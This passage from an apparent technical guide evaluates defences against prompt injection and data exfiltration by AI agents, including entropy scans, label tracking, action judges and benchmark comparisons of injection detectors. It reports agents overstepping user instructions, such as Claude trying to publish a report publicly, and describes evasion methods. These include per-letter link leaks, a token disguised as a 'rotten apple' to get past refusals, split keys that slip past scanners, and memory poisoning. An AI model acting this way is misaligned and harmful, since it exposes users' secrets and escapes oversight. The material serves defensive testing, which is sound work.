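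Anthropic's fetch tool doesn't let Claude open an address that Claude has constructed itself, which serves the same purpose. But the tool accepts any address in the user's message, and many applications paste text from outsiders into that message, as Willison noted in 2025.

An agent can also leak data through its choice of which existing addresses to visit. In the attack on Claude that posed as an identity check, the attacker's site offered a separate link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the user's name by following them. Each choice among 26 links can convey up to about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). Anthropic's tool also offers a limit on the number of fetches, which reduces how much can leak this way but cuts short research that needs many pages.

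A stricter option is to cut off most outgoing requests. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that limits browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads. Company administrators still decide which connected apps are available. OpenAI advises them against letting an app write anything unless they can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result. Willison likes that the limits are fixed rules, which planted text can't override, but he infers that ChatGPT's normal settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker. A rule this strict would also stop the office assistant from sending the brochure.

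### Searches for secrets

If the destination is acceptable, the next step is to search the outgoing text for secrets. Some have a recognisable format. For example, one common type of login token starts with "eyJ", so a program can look for long strings that begin this way. In a 2025 demonstration that Willison describes, researchers used the same clue to steal a token through the code editor Cursor. Models often refuse to hand over keys, so the researchers planted a request for a "rotten apple" that started with "eyJ". The name could mislead a model, but a format search would still have found the token.

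Other keys have no fixed format, but their characters look random. Shannon entropy measures this in bits per character:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of the string that each different character makes up. In "brochure", six letters appear once and the letter r appears twice, so

*H* = 6 × (1/8 × 3) + (1/4 × 2) = 2.75

In the invented key q7Zt2LxV9mKc4RbW, all 16 characters are different, so

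*H* = 16 × (1/16 × 4) = 4

A threshold of 3.5 would flag the key and let the word through. But a string of *n* characters can't score above log₂ *n*, so a four-character piece of the key scores at most 2, less than "brochure". A key sent in small pieces gets through unless the scanner puts the pieces back together. The search also flags harmless strings such as tracking codes, order numbers and links to shared documents, because they look as random as keys. It would even flag the word "uncopyrightable", which scores 3.9 because its 15 letters are all different.

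Re-encoding a key can hide its format, although the encoded version may still look random. Neither search does much to protect the customer list, which consists of ordinary names and addresses. Keeping keys out of the agent's closed environment protects them more reliably than searching does, because, as Anthropic observes in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), credentials can't leave that environment if they never enter it.

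### Planted markers

A firm can make ordinary data easier to recognise by planting markers in it. It could add invented customers to its customer list, each with a unique email address, and block any outgoing text that contains one of those addresses. An exact match is strong evidence that the text came from the list, but it doesn't prove theft, because an employee who sends the whole list to the firm's accountant would also trigger the block.

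Markers can miss a partial theft. Suppose the list has 1,000 entries, of which 10 are markers, and an agent sends out 50 entries chosen at random. Each marker has a 5% chance of being among them, so the chance of catching the theft is about

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Re-encoding or summarising the list can also prevent an exact match. The markers may still be useful afterwards, because a message to an invented customer's address would show the firm that its list had leaked.

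### Labels that follow private data

Searches and markers fail when data changes form. A label records where data came from, so it can survive rewording and encoding. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, combines labels at each step by a rule that, slightly simplified, reads:

λ(step) = λ(context) ⊔ λ(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(*x*ₙ)

Each *x* is an input to the step, λ is its label, and the context covers whatever led the program to take the step. The symbol ⊔ combines the labels, making the result as confidential as the most confidential input and as untrusted as the least trusted one. The program allows a tool call only if the combined label meets the tool's policy, so a single unsuitable input is enough to block it.

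Suppose the firm labels its customer list "company only". If the assistant summarises the list or translates it into French, the new text inherits the label, and the message tool won't send it to an outsider. Labels can also expose the false address for the printer, which came from an outsider's email. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients would block the message, even though its contents are harmless. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as content. But a trusted-recipients policy would also stop the assistant from writing to a supplier who really had changed address.

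The main difficulty is that a language model mixes everything it reads. Once the assistant opens one confidential file, any later message might contain something from it. A cautious program would then label even "Thursday at ten is fine" as company-only and refuse to send it to the printer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

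Developers have tried several ways to limit the spread:

- Some programs give the model a named placeholder in place of the data. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this reduces excessive labelling but slows the agent considerably.
- *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) labels cautiously, then gives a second model the protected records and the proposed message. The model judges whether the message derives from the records, including by paraphrase. It returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", because an explanation could itself leak something.
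- *SafeFlow* (2026) lets a language model point out evidence but not authorise a release. Its rule against exfiltration looks for a protected source followed by an external send.

Labels also fail if the firm mislabels a file, a tool drops the label, or the policy treats an attacker's account on a permitted service as internal.

### Comparing the action with the user's request

The last check is a language model that judges whether a proposed action fits what the user asked for. Unlike the task-aware judges for incoming text, it examines the agent's tool calls. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents one that developers can add to their own agents. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the agent tries to check the weather and wire money to an unknown recipient. The judge compares the calls with the user's goal and scores its confidence that they don't match.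 If the score reaches a threshold, 0.7 in the sample settings, the guardrail raises an alarm before the calls run. The guardrail also checks what tools return for unrelated content, such as bank details in a weather report.

OpenAI tells developers that the judge doesn't flag reasonable steps towards the user's goal, even poor ones. The judge should therefore stop the office assistant from sending the customer list, but probably not from sending the brochure to a false address.

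An earlier version of OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* reported results on 1,000 synthetic samples, half of them attacks. The newer version uses 1,046 samples from AgentDojo and 537 synthetic attacks. The table shows the detection rate when the false-positive rate is at most 1%.

| Judge model | Earlier test | Newer test | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (default) | 98.6% | 0% | 1.5 seconds |
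| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 0% | 1.7 seconds |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.8% | 0% | 5.9 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 58% | 4.0 seconds |

The zeros look worse than they are because the newer test has only 97 harmless samples, so one false alarm already puts the false-positive rate above 1%. A zero means that at least one harmless sample scored as high as the highest-scoring attack. OpenAI also reports that the default model had a precision of 99.86% when it caught 95% of attacks, which works out at about two false alarms among the 97 harmless samples, or a false-positive rate of about 2%. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 7%.

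The high precision is misleading because about 94% of the samples were attacks, so a scanner that flagged everything would have had a precision of about 94%. The AgentDojo attacks also all used the same template, so neither test shows how well the judge would perform on the variety of attacks and harmless requests in a real office.

Anthropic uses a judge to check Claude Code's actions, and withholds the agent's explanations and the tool outputs from the judge so that the agent can't talk it into approving something. Without the user's messages, the judge missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

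The judge missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, in which the agent had exceeded its instructions with no attacker involved. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate, partly because it also counted file edits that never reach the judge.

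Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the judge now has a category of actions it should never approve, including exfiltration. Before an agent publishes code, the judge also checks whether the destination is public or private, since a command that is routine for a private destination can cause a leak if the destination is public. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the judge with synthetic attacks before and after these and other changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In one real case inside Anthropic, the judge blocked Claude from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive had failed.

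In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models with these protections on. But only 0.09% succeeded with the protections off, so the test gives little evidence of how much the judge helped. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the researcher Johann Rehberger later ran attacks that succeeded three or four times each, though he tried each one only five times.

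### A detector that looks only at the order of actions

Judges can add seconds to every action, while a detector that looks only at which tools an agent called and in what order takes microseconds and never reads private data. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) builds such a detector and shows why it doesn't work on its own.

The detector targets memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants rules in an agent's memory, as in ZombieAgent. In Leong's attacks, the planted rule was to send emails to an outside address. If the address exists only in memory, and the agent can read memory only through a tool, the agent has to look up the address before sending anything to it. In tests of this set-up, the agent looked up the address first in all 289 successful attacks.

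Leong trained a classifier on the number and order of tool calls, without the contents or recipients of messages. It caught about 98% of successful attacks. But the other sessions in its training data were failed attacks, so this result doesn't measure how often it would flag ordinary work.

Leong then measured this in a study whose plan he registered before collecting the data. Thirteen models each ran 320 harmless sessions, 4,160 in total, in which the agent's task was to email a status update to its team. The agent's memory held zero, one, three or five ordinary facts, such as meeting times and deadlines, and its instructions made looking them up either mandatory or optional.

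The detector flagged 1,713 of the 4,160 sessions, or 41%. It flagged every session in which the agent consulted its memory before sending, even once, and none of the others. The false-positive rate was 24.7% when lookups were optional and 57.6% when they were mandatory. Leong had predicted that more stored facts would cause more false alarms, but the rate fell from 57.6% with one fact to 54.9% with three and 52.2% with five.

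The rate also depended on whether the agent checked its memory before sending the email. It was 76–100% for models that usually did, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and zero for GPT-4.1 and others that did not. This behavior can change with the tools. When GPT-4.1 had a memory tool that searched by meaning, it searched before sending in 33 of 40 harmless sessions.

Even at the lowest of the two overall rates, 24.7%, most alarms would be false. If 1% of sessions were attacks, precision would be

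(0.98 × 0.01) / (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.247 × 0.99) ≈ 3.9%

or about 25 false alarms for every real attack.

An earlier version of the paper recommended using the detector as a first filter, followed by a check for recipients outside the organisation. Leong tested this combination on harmless tasks that required an email to a client, supplier or auditor. The agents sent 129 such emails. The recipient check alone flagged all of them, because every recipient was outside the organisation, and the combination flagged 58, or 45%. Leong withdrew the recommendation.

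The detector also misses attacks when the program loads memories into the conversation without a tool call. In a test with GPT-4.1, it flagged all 39 successful attacks that used a memory tool and none of the 57 in which the program supplied the memory. A firm can make these lookups visible to the detector by logging them too, but that wouldn't reduce its false alarms.

Leong built the harmless sessions around looking something up and sending an email, so 41% is not an estimate of the false-positive rate in a typical office. The alarms matched the lookups exactly, which is more informative because it shows that the detector was detecting a normal way of working. The brochure task follows the same pattern, since the assistant opens a company file and then sends it to an outsider. *SafeFlow*'s rule about a protected source and an external send could flag it too, if the firm had labelled the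 draft as protected. To distinguish this task from a theft, a check must determine whether the printer should receive the draft, which depends on the employee's request and the firm's rules about who may have the file.

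## Testing a scanner on the agent's own traffic

Leong's detector looked excellent until he ran it on ordinary work. Published scores for other scanners may be just as misleading, because they come from someone else's texts rather than the emails, calendar entries and files that a firm's own agent reads. In October 2026, Zhuowen Liu described a way to test scanners on an agent's tool outputs and used it to compare fifteen detectors and two task-aware judges. The detector that did best on one well-known benchmark caught almost nothing on another.

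### The replay procedure

The test needs harmless tool outputs and outputs with planted attacks, and the two should otherwise be as alike as possible. Liu's procedure has five steps:

1. Choose tasks with known correct tool calls. Run these calls without a language model, in an environment that contains no attacks, and save each output exactly as the agent would receive it.
2. Plant attacks wherever an outsider could write, such as the body of an email or the description of a calendar event, and run the same calls again.
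3. Compare each new output with the clean output of the same call. Label it an attack if the two differ and harmless if they are identical.
4. Run the scanner on all the outputs and find the threshold at which it flags only a small share of the harmless ones, such as 1%.
5. Measure the share of attacks that the scanner catches at this threshold. Also count the tasks in which it flags at least one harmless output, since a single false alarm can stop a task.

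For the brochure task, the clean run would save the printer's email, the calendar entries and the draft. The tester could then add the fake IT notice to the body of the email, but shouldn't change the sender's address, because the email service fills that in. The test leaves out the language model because an agent may choose different calls each time, which would leave nothing to compare.

Liu first tried searching the outputs for the planted text instead of comparing two runs. AgentDojo breaks long texts into new lines when it formats them, so the search missed all the outputs that contained one common attack template and labelled them harmless. Any scanner that correctly flagged these outputs would have appeared to be raising false alarms.

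Liu used simulated data, and a firm that uses its own data will need some extra steps. A real mailbox may already contain an attack, so someone has to check the outputs assumed to be harmless. Both runs need the same frozen copy of the data, because otherwise a newly arrived email would look like a planted attack. Calls that send or delete things should go to a test account.

The number of harmless outputs tested limits how low a false-positive rate the test can show. If a scanner flags none of *n* independent harmless outputs, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. A firm would need about 300 outputs without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

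### Fifteen detectors and two judges

Liu used three benchmarks. AgentDojo supplied 339 clean outputs from 97 tasks in simulated offices, banks, travel agencies and chat workspaces. Liu ran the same calls with three of AgentDojo's attack templates, which gave 432 outputs with attacks. The second benchmark, tau-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. It supplied 1,533 clean outputs, and Liu made another 584 outputs with attacks by adding instructions to product names, which an outside seller could write on a real marketplace. The instructions came from InjecAgent, another collection of attacks on agents.

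The third benchmark, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and answers to coding questions, with and without planted instructions. Developers and buyers often use it to compare scanners, although its texts are not an agent's tool outputs. Liu used 1,200 harmless texts and 2,435 with attacks.

In the table, "flagged" is the share of harmless outputs that a detector flags at its default threshold, and "stopped" is the share of tasks with at least one such false alarm. "Caught" is the detection rate at a threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on the same benchmark. AD stands for AgentDojo and TB for tau-bench.

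| Detector | AD flagged | AD stopped | AD caught | TB flagged | TB stopped | TB caught | BIPIA caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 46.2% | 67.7% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
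| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9% | 3.1% | 61.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| TestSavant | 3.2% | 10.3% | 27.8% | 1.8% | 3.4% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 23.4% | 93.1% | 99.6% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1% | 7.2% | 20.8% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 4.4% | 6.7% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
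| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 9.5% | 4.8% | 9.3% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| ProtectAI v2, small | 12.1% | 34.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 11.0% | 20.9% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 6.8% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 66.9% | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5 7B) | – | – | 57.4% | 4.4% | 9.0% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
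| Judge (Llama 3.1 8B) | – | – | 55.3% | 5.4% | 9.6% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 93%. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short confirmation, and PIGuard scores that confirmation 1.00, the highest possible score. A firm that blocks everything PIGuard flags would stop this task even though there was no attack.

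False alarms also add up over a task. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs but would have stopped 69% of the tasks. That is close to the 71% expected if each output were flagged independently (1 − 0.7³·⁵, since a task has about 3.5 outputs on average). The scanner flagged only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, so testing it on ordinary prose would not have revealed the problem.

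PIGuard had the highest detection rate on BIPIA, 95.1%. On AgentDojo, it caught 73% of attacks at its default threshold, but also flagged a fifth of the harmless outputs. With the threshold raised so that it flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of the attacks. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, caught 82.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and 100% on tau-bench, but only 37.7% on BIPIA.

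#### How far one benchmark predicts another

Liu measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's coefficient. For every pair of detectors, it checks whether both benchmarks put the same one ahead. Ignoring ties,

*K* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs.

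For detection, *K* was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, so using the order of two detectors on one benchmark to predict their order on the other would be no better than tossing a coin. *K* was 0.31 between BIPIA and tau-bench, and 0.28 between AgentDojo and tau-bench, where about 64% of pairs of detectors kept their order. None of these values differs clearly from zero, but a moderate relationship would be hard to confirm with only fifteen detectors.

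For false positives on the two agent benchmarks, *K* was 0.67, so about five in six pairs of scanners kept their order. A scanner that often flags one agent's harmless outputs will probably do the same with another's. A firm can measure false positives without planting any attacks, so it makes sense to measure them first and discard the worst scanners early.

#### How precise the results are

The AgentDojo detection rates are less precise than they look. The 585 harmless outputs appear to be the same 195 texts counted once for each attack template. A 1% limit on false positives therefore allows a detector to flag only one or two different texts, and a single unusual text can move the threshold a lot. This probably explains why the 95% interval for the Llama judge runs from 27% to 75%. The gap between PIGuard's 2.1% and Horizon-Labs' 82.2% is far too large for this imprecision to explain,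 and five other AgentDojo templates gave similar figures, 7.9% for PIGuard and 87.9% for Horizon-Labs.

Liu also chose each threshold separately for each benchmark, using the same harmless texts as in the test. A firm has to choose one threshold in advance, so it should expect somewhat worse results. The comparison covers only detectors that anyone can download, some after accepting a licence, and excludes commercial scanning services.

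### Training data and missed attacks

Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for texts from the benchmarks and found 1,116 from BIPIA. BIPIA splits its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half in PIGuard's data, but none from the test half. PIGuard's developers had therefore followed the benchmark's rules, and the 95.1% covers only attacks that PIGuard had not seen. But both halves come from the same source and appear in the same kinds of emails and tables, so the test was still much like the training.

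Having seen an attack's wording in training did not by itself help PIGuard detect it. PIGuard's training data also includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. In the tau-bench test, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs that contained one of these 53 instructions and 55.8% of those with an instruction it had never seen.

Horizon-Labs publishes the script that assembles its training data. Liu searched the five training data sources that contain agent or tool-output attacks and found nothing from any of the benchmarks. The search could find only exact copies, so it may have missed reworded ones. The training data does contain the same type of text as the agent benchmarks, structured tool outputs with planted instructions.

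Liu concludes that a detector works on texts similar in form to its training texts. The PIGuard results support this well, but there are exceptions. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent-style inputs, yet it caught only 20.1% of attacks on AgentDojo. The two versions of Prompt Guard 2 had no such training, according to their documentation, yet caught 58–69% of attacks on both agent benchmarks. Only the developers of PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough for an audit, so outsiders can't check how far training explains the other detectors' scores.

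The detectors also did poorly on particular types of attack. BIPIA sorts its attacks into five groups by goal, and the hardest to detect were those that ask for an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these and Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, while no other method caught more than 20%. Sheltron caught 87% of attacks that change how the assistant answers the user's question, but only 16% of one group of attacks on code. The Qwen judge had nearly the opposite pattern, catching 61–69% of attacks on code. A firm that mainly fears data theft can worry less about unrelated harmless tasks, but it should check that its test includes the attack goals it cares about.

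The two judges did fairly well on the agent benchmarks but worse than Horizon-Labs, even though they could read the user's request. The Llama judge's results, at least, are unlikely to come from memorised test data, because its training data ends six months before AgentDojo's release. Sheltron did worse when given the request, which its documentation doesn't recommend. Its detection rate on AgentDojo fell to 9.0%, and it flagged 69.7% of the harmless tau-bench outputs.

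The results suggest a shortlist of Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 for a firm choosing among these fifteen scanners. These four kept false alarms near zero on both agent benchmarks and caught more than half of the attacks on each. But the shortlist is only a starting point, because Prompt Guard 2 did poorly in the AlignSentinel tests.

### The case for low false-positive rates

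Liu reports detection at a 1% false-positive rate, a practice that Jacob and colleagues had argued for in 2025. Because attacks are rare, they recommend that developers decide what false-positive rate is acceptable before setting the threshold and measuring detection. Using a default threshold gives false alarms and missed attacks equal weight.

The PromptShield paper tested Meta's first Prompt Guard on about 24,000 texts from its own benchmark. At the default threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless texts. Raising the threshold to 0.99988 lowered the false-positive rate to about 1% and the detection rate to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% detection at the same false-positive rate in its own tests.

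Jacob and colleagues also found that a popular summary score, AUC, can favour the wrong detector. AUC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text. Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.874 and InjecGuard only 0.765, but at a 1% false-positive rate InjecGuard caught 20.4% of attacks and Prompt Guard 12.8%. AUC covers every threshold, including many that would raise too many false alarms to be usable. InjecGuard gave the same scores as PIGuard on every text Liu tried, so the two seem to be one detector. If so, that detector has caught 95%, 53%, 20% and 2% of attacks on four benchmarks, all at a 1% false-positive rate.

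Jacob and colleagues trained a detector that caught 94.8% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 65.3% at 0.1% and 47.5% at 0.05%. The detection rate therefore depends heavily on how many false alarms are allowed. The detector had an advantage over the others tested, because its training and test attacks used some of the same basic constructions with different wording. The researchers admit that they should not have set the thresholds on the test data. Their benchmark also leaves out tool calls.

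Later work tested whether such scores hold up on unfamiliar texts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts in total. The AUC was 0.996 when the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one. The AUC also fell by at least 8 points for classifiers based on each of three other language models.

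The usual test lets a classifier succeed by recognising where a text came from. Several of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so recognising the dataset is enough to give the right answer. Another of Fomin's classifiers identified the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. But the gap was also large for datasets that mix attacks with harmless texts, so this shortcut can't be the whole explanation. Fomin studied classifiers trained for the experiment, and Liu extended the question to detectors that firms can install, testing them on tool outputs and counting the tasks they would stop.

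### Attacks written against live defences

Most benchmarks fill a few attack templates with different requests. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that collected attacks from people who could keep rewriting them.

Participants sent emails to a simulated assistant that had a tool for sending messages. The user asked the assistant for a summary of recent emails or the answer to a question, and the participant tried to make it send a message the user had not requested. At the hardest level, this message had to contain a profit forecast from someone else's email. An attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the participant's email, the defence did not flag it, and the assistant called the tool with exactly the right recipient and content.

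The organisers explained to participants how the defences worked and, after each attempt, told them which of these stages it had passed. Failed attempts carried no penalty. The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and a second, with stronger defences, from March to April 2025. In total, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts with 208,095 different texts.

Fewer than 1% of the attempts in the first phase succeeded, partly because attackers again found it hard to get past a scanner and persuade the agent in the same attempt. About 19% of the attempts that the defences flagged would have triggered the tool, but only 4% of those they missed triggered it.

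Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran each detector on all the emails that had triggered the tool, 25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second. They also ran the detectors on 1,000 real office emails from Enron, a former US energy company. The ranges for the text classifier cover two versions of it.

| Detector | Caught, first phase | Caught, second phase | Harmless Enron emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
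| Microsoft's text classifier | 60–68% | 43–49% | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% | 5.7% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |

The judge was also the hardest to beat during the first phase. Teams that got past it needed 506 attempts on average, compared with 89 for the text classifier. But the comparison in the table is uneven, because the judge flagged one in twenty of the Enron emails and the classifier flagged none. With a lower threshold, the classifier would have caught more attacks, though the contest data doesn't show how many. All the defences together raised detection in the first phase to 99.8%, but they also flagged 10% of the Enron emails.

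The judge had raised no false alarms on the organisers' synthetic emails. The Enron emails are longer and contain forwarded threads, signatures and ordinary requests to send a report. A firm that tested the judge only on synthetic emails would have missed the 5% false-alarm rate.

#### What the benchmarks leave out

Damianakis and Psounis compared texts from the contest's first phase with attack templates from thirteen benchmarks. The table gives the shares for three of their classes.

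| Source | Templates | Structural spoofing | Social engineering | Obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB, an agent benchmark | 2,000 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 94% | 89% | 8% |
| All thirteen benchmarks | 4,663 | 35% | 29% | 5% |
| LLMail-Inject sample | 4,000 | 76% | 67% | 69% |

The contest's attacks relied more on fake formats and social engineering than the benchmarks' attacks do, and they used disguised wording more than ten times as often. AgentDojo seems to cover fake formats and social engineering well, but it has only 36 templates, so a detector can score well by recognising a few phrases. Horizon-Labs scored 100% on tau-bench, but the attacks there came from InjecAgent, which contains no social engineering, so the score is no evidence that it would catch the notice from the "IT department".

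These are shares of attempted attacks, most of which failed, and the contest involved only one kind of assistant. Still, some models were much more vulnerable to the contest's texts than to benchmark attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that GPT-5 complied with about 23% of the contest's texts, compared with at most 0.2% of the attacks in standard agent benchmarks.

The contest's organisers have published its texts, so a firm can use them in its own test. It will have to adapt them to its agent's tools, but many can still work after being adapted. When Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model rewrite successful attacks to request a file upload, 28% still worked on GPT-4o, and 45% worked when the new goal was deleting calendar entries. The firm should also write some attacks itself, since a scanner's developer may have trained it on the published ones.

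Detection rates measured on fixed attacks are upper limits, because attackers who adapt to a defence lower its detection rate. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also stresses this risk.

### A checklist for a vendor's accuracy claim

1. Ask for the detection rate and the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Accuracy, the share of all texts that a scanner labels correctly, can hide both. In the invented example of 1,000 texts with 20 attacks, the scanner was 94.9% accurate, but one that never raised an alarm would have been 98% accurate.

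2. Check how many harmless texts the vendor used. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a detector with 98.49% accuracy and a 0.5% false-positive rate on 465 texts. If about half of those were harmless, 0.5% is a single false alarm, and the true rate could easily be 2%.

3. Find out what the harmless texts were. Chat prompts, essays and invented emails say little about how often a scanner will flag calendar entries or the confirmation of a password change.

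4. Work out the false-positive rate if the vendor gives only precision. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* recommended PIGuard after it caught 96% of BIPIA's email attacks with 79% precision, and 94% of its table attacks with 88% precision. Both results imply that PIGuard flagged about 26% of the harmless texts, which were the same chat prompts each time. Precision was higher for tables only because that test had twice as many attacks.

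5. Ask whether the test attacks came from the same source as the training data. A vendor can keep the two sets separate, as PIGuard's developers did, and still get a score that doesn't carry over to other texts.

6. Count the different attack templates, not the test cases. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a filter that caught 99.53% of attacks on AgentDojo without a false alarm, but the paper's full title raises the question of whether the field needs stronger benchmarks. A useful test also includes false claims of authority and forged approvals.

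7. Ask when the vendor set the threshold. If it did so after seeing the test results, the same threshold may give a different false-positive rate on new texts.

8. Look for results from someone who doesn't sell the scanner. Meta's *LlamaFirewall* gives the larger Prompt Guard 2 a detection rate of 97.5% at a 1% false-positive rate on English texts. At the same rate, Liu measured 69.4% on AgentDojo, 57.9% on tau-bench and 10.4% on BIPIA.

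9. Ask for a trial on the firm's own tool outputs before signing, and count the tasks that the scanner would have stopped.

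## Why harmless text is flagged, and how to reduce false alarms

When a firm tests a scanner on its own tool outputs, the scanner will flag some harmless texts. Sorting these by cause helps, because a fix for one cause may not help with another. Published tests point to five common causes.

| Cause | Example | What a scanner would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger words | A programmer asks whether to ignore a warning | How the sentence uses the word |
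| Security writing | A bulletin quotes an attack to warn staff about it | Whether the writer is quoting the instruction or giving it |
| Real instructions | A checkout page tells the visitor to log in first | Whether the step serves the user's task |
| Real notices | A manager asks for the customer list before noon | Whether the manager wrote it and may have the list |
| Unusual formats | A page of badges, links and tables | What this tool's output normally looks like |

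GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs, provides many examples of the first two. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched a month of GitHub discussions for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. Of the 123 matches left after excluding the output of AI review tools and text by the projects' owners, 116 were false alarms. In 53 of these, the phrase was ordinary English, such as "return exactly". Another 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 were tests of software that detects or removes injections.

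Trained classifiers also have trouble with quoted attacks. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested two of them on 2,386 harmless documents that quote or discuss attacks. A simple word-based classifier flagged 51.9%, and the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. The documents were chosen to be difficult, so these rates don't apply to ordinary mail. But a firm whose agent reads security bulletins should include some in its test.

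Instructions cause false alarms even when they have nothing to do with security. The defence in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) flagged 5.7% of harmless texts, mostly ones with instruction-like language, such as technical documentation. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 90% of harmless instructions addressed to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

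Larger models raise fewer false alarms, but they still raise some. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 models detect injections in web pages, which are full of legitimate instructions such as button labels and help text. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14–15% of the harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4–5%, but the accuracy figures imply that it caught about 80% of the attacks in the HTML versions of the pages, compared with about 97% for GPT-6 Astra.

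### NotInject and the training fix for trigger words

Trigger words got their own test set, NotInject, in October 2024. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built it in four steps:

1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless texts, and picked out those that ranked much higher among the attacks.
2. GPT-4o mini removed words with no clear link to attacks, and three people with security expertise rated the rest.
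3. GPT-4o mini wrote 339 harmless sentences with the remaining words. A third of the sentences contained one trigger word, a third contained two, and a third contained three.
4. The model and then human reviewers checked that no sentence contained an attack.

The first step scores each word *w* by

Δ*r*(*w*) = *R*ₕ(*w*) − *R*ₐ(*w*)

where *R*ₕ is its rank in the harmless texts and *R*ₐ its rank in the attacks, counting the most frequent word as 1. If "ignore" ranked 2,000th in the harmless texts and 40th in the attacks, its score would be 1,960.

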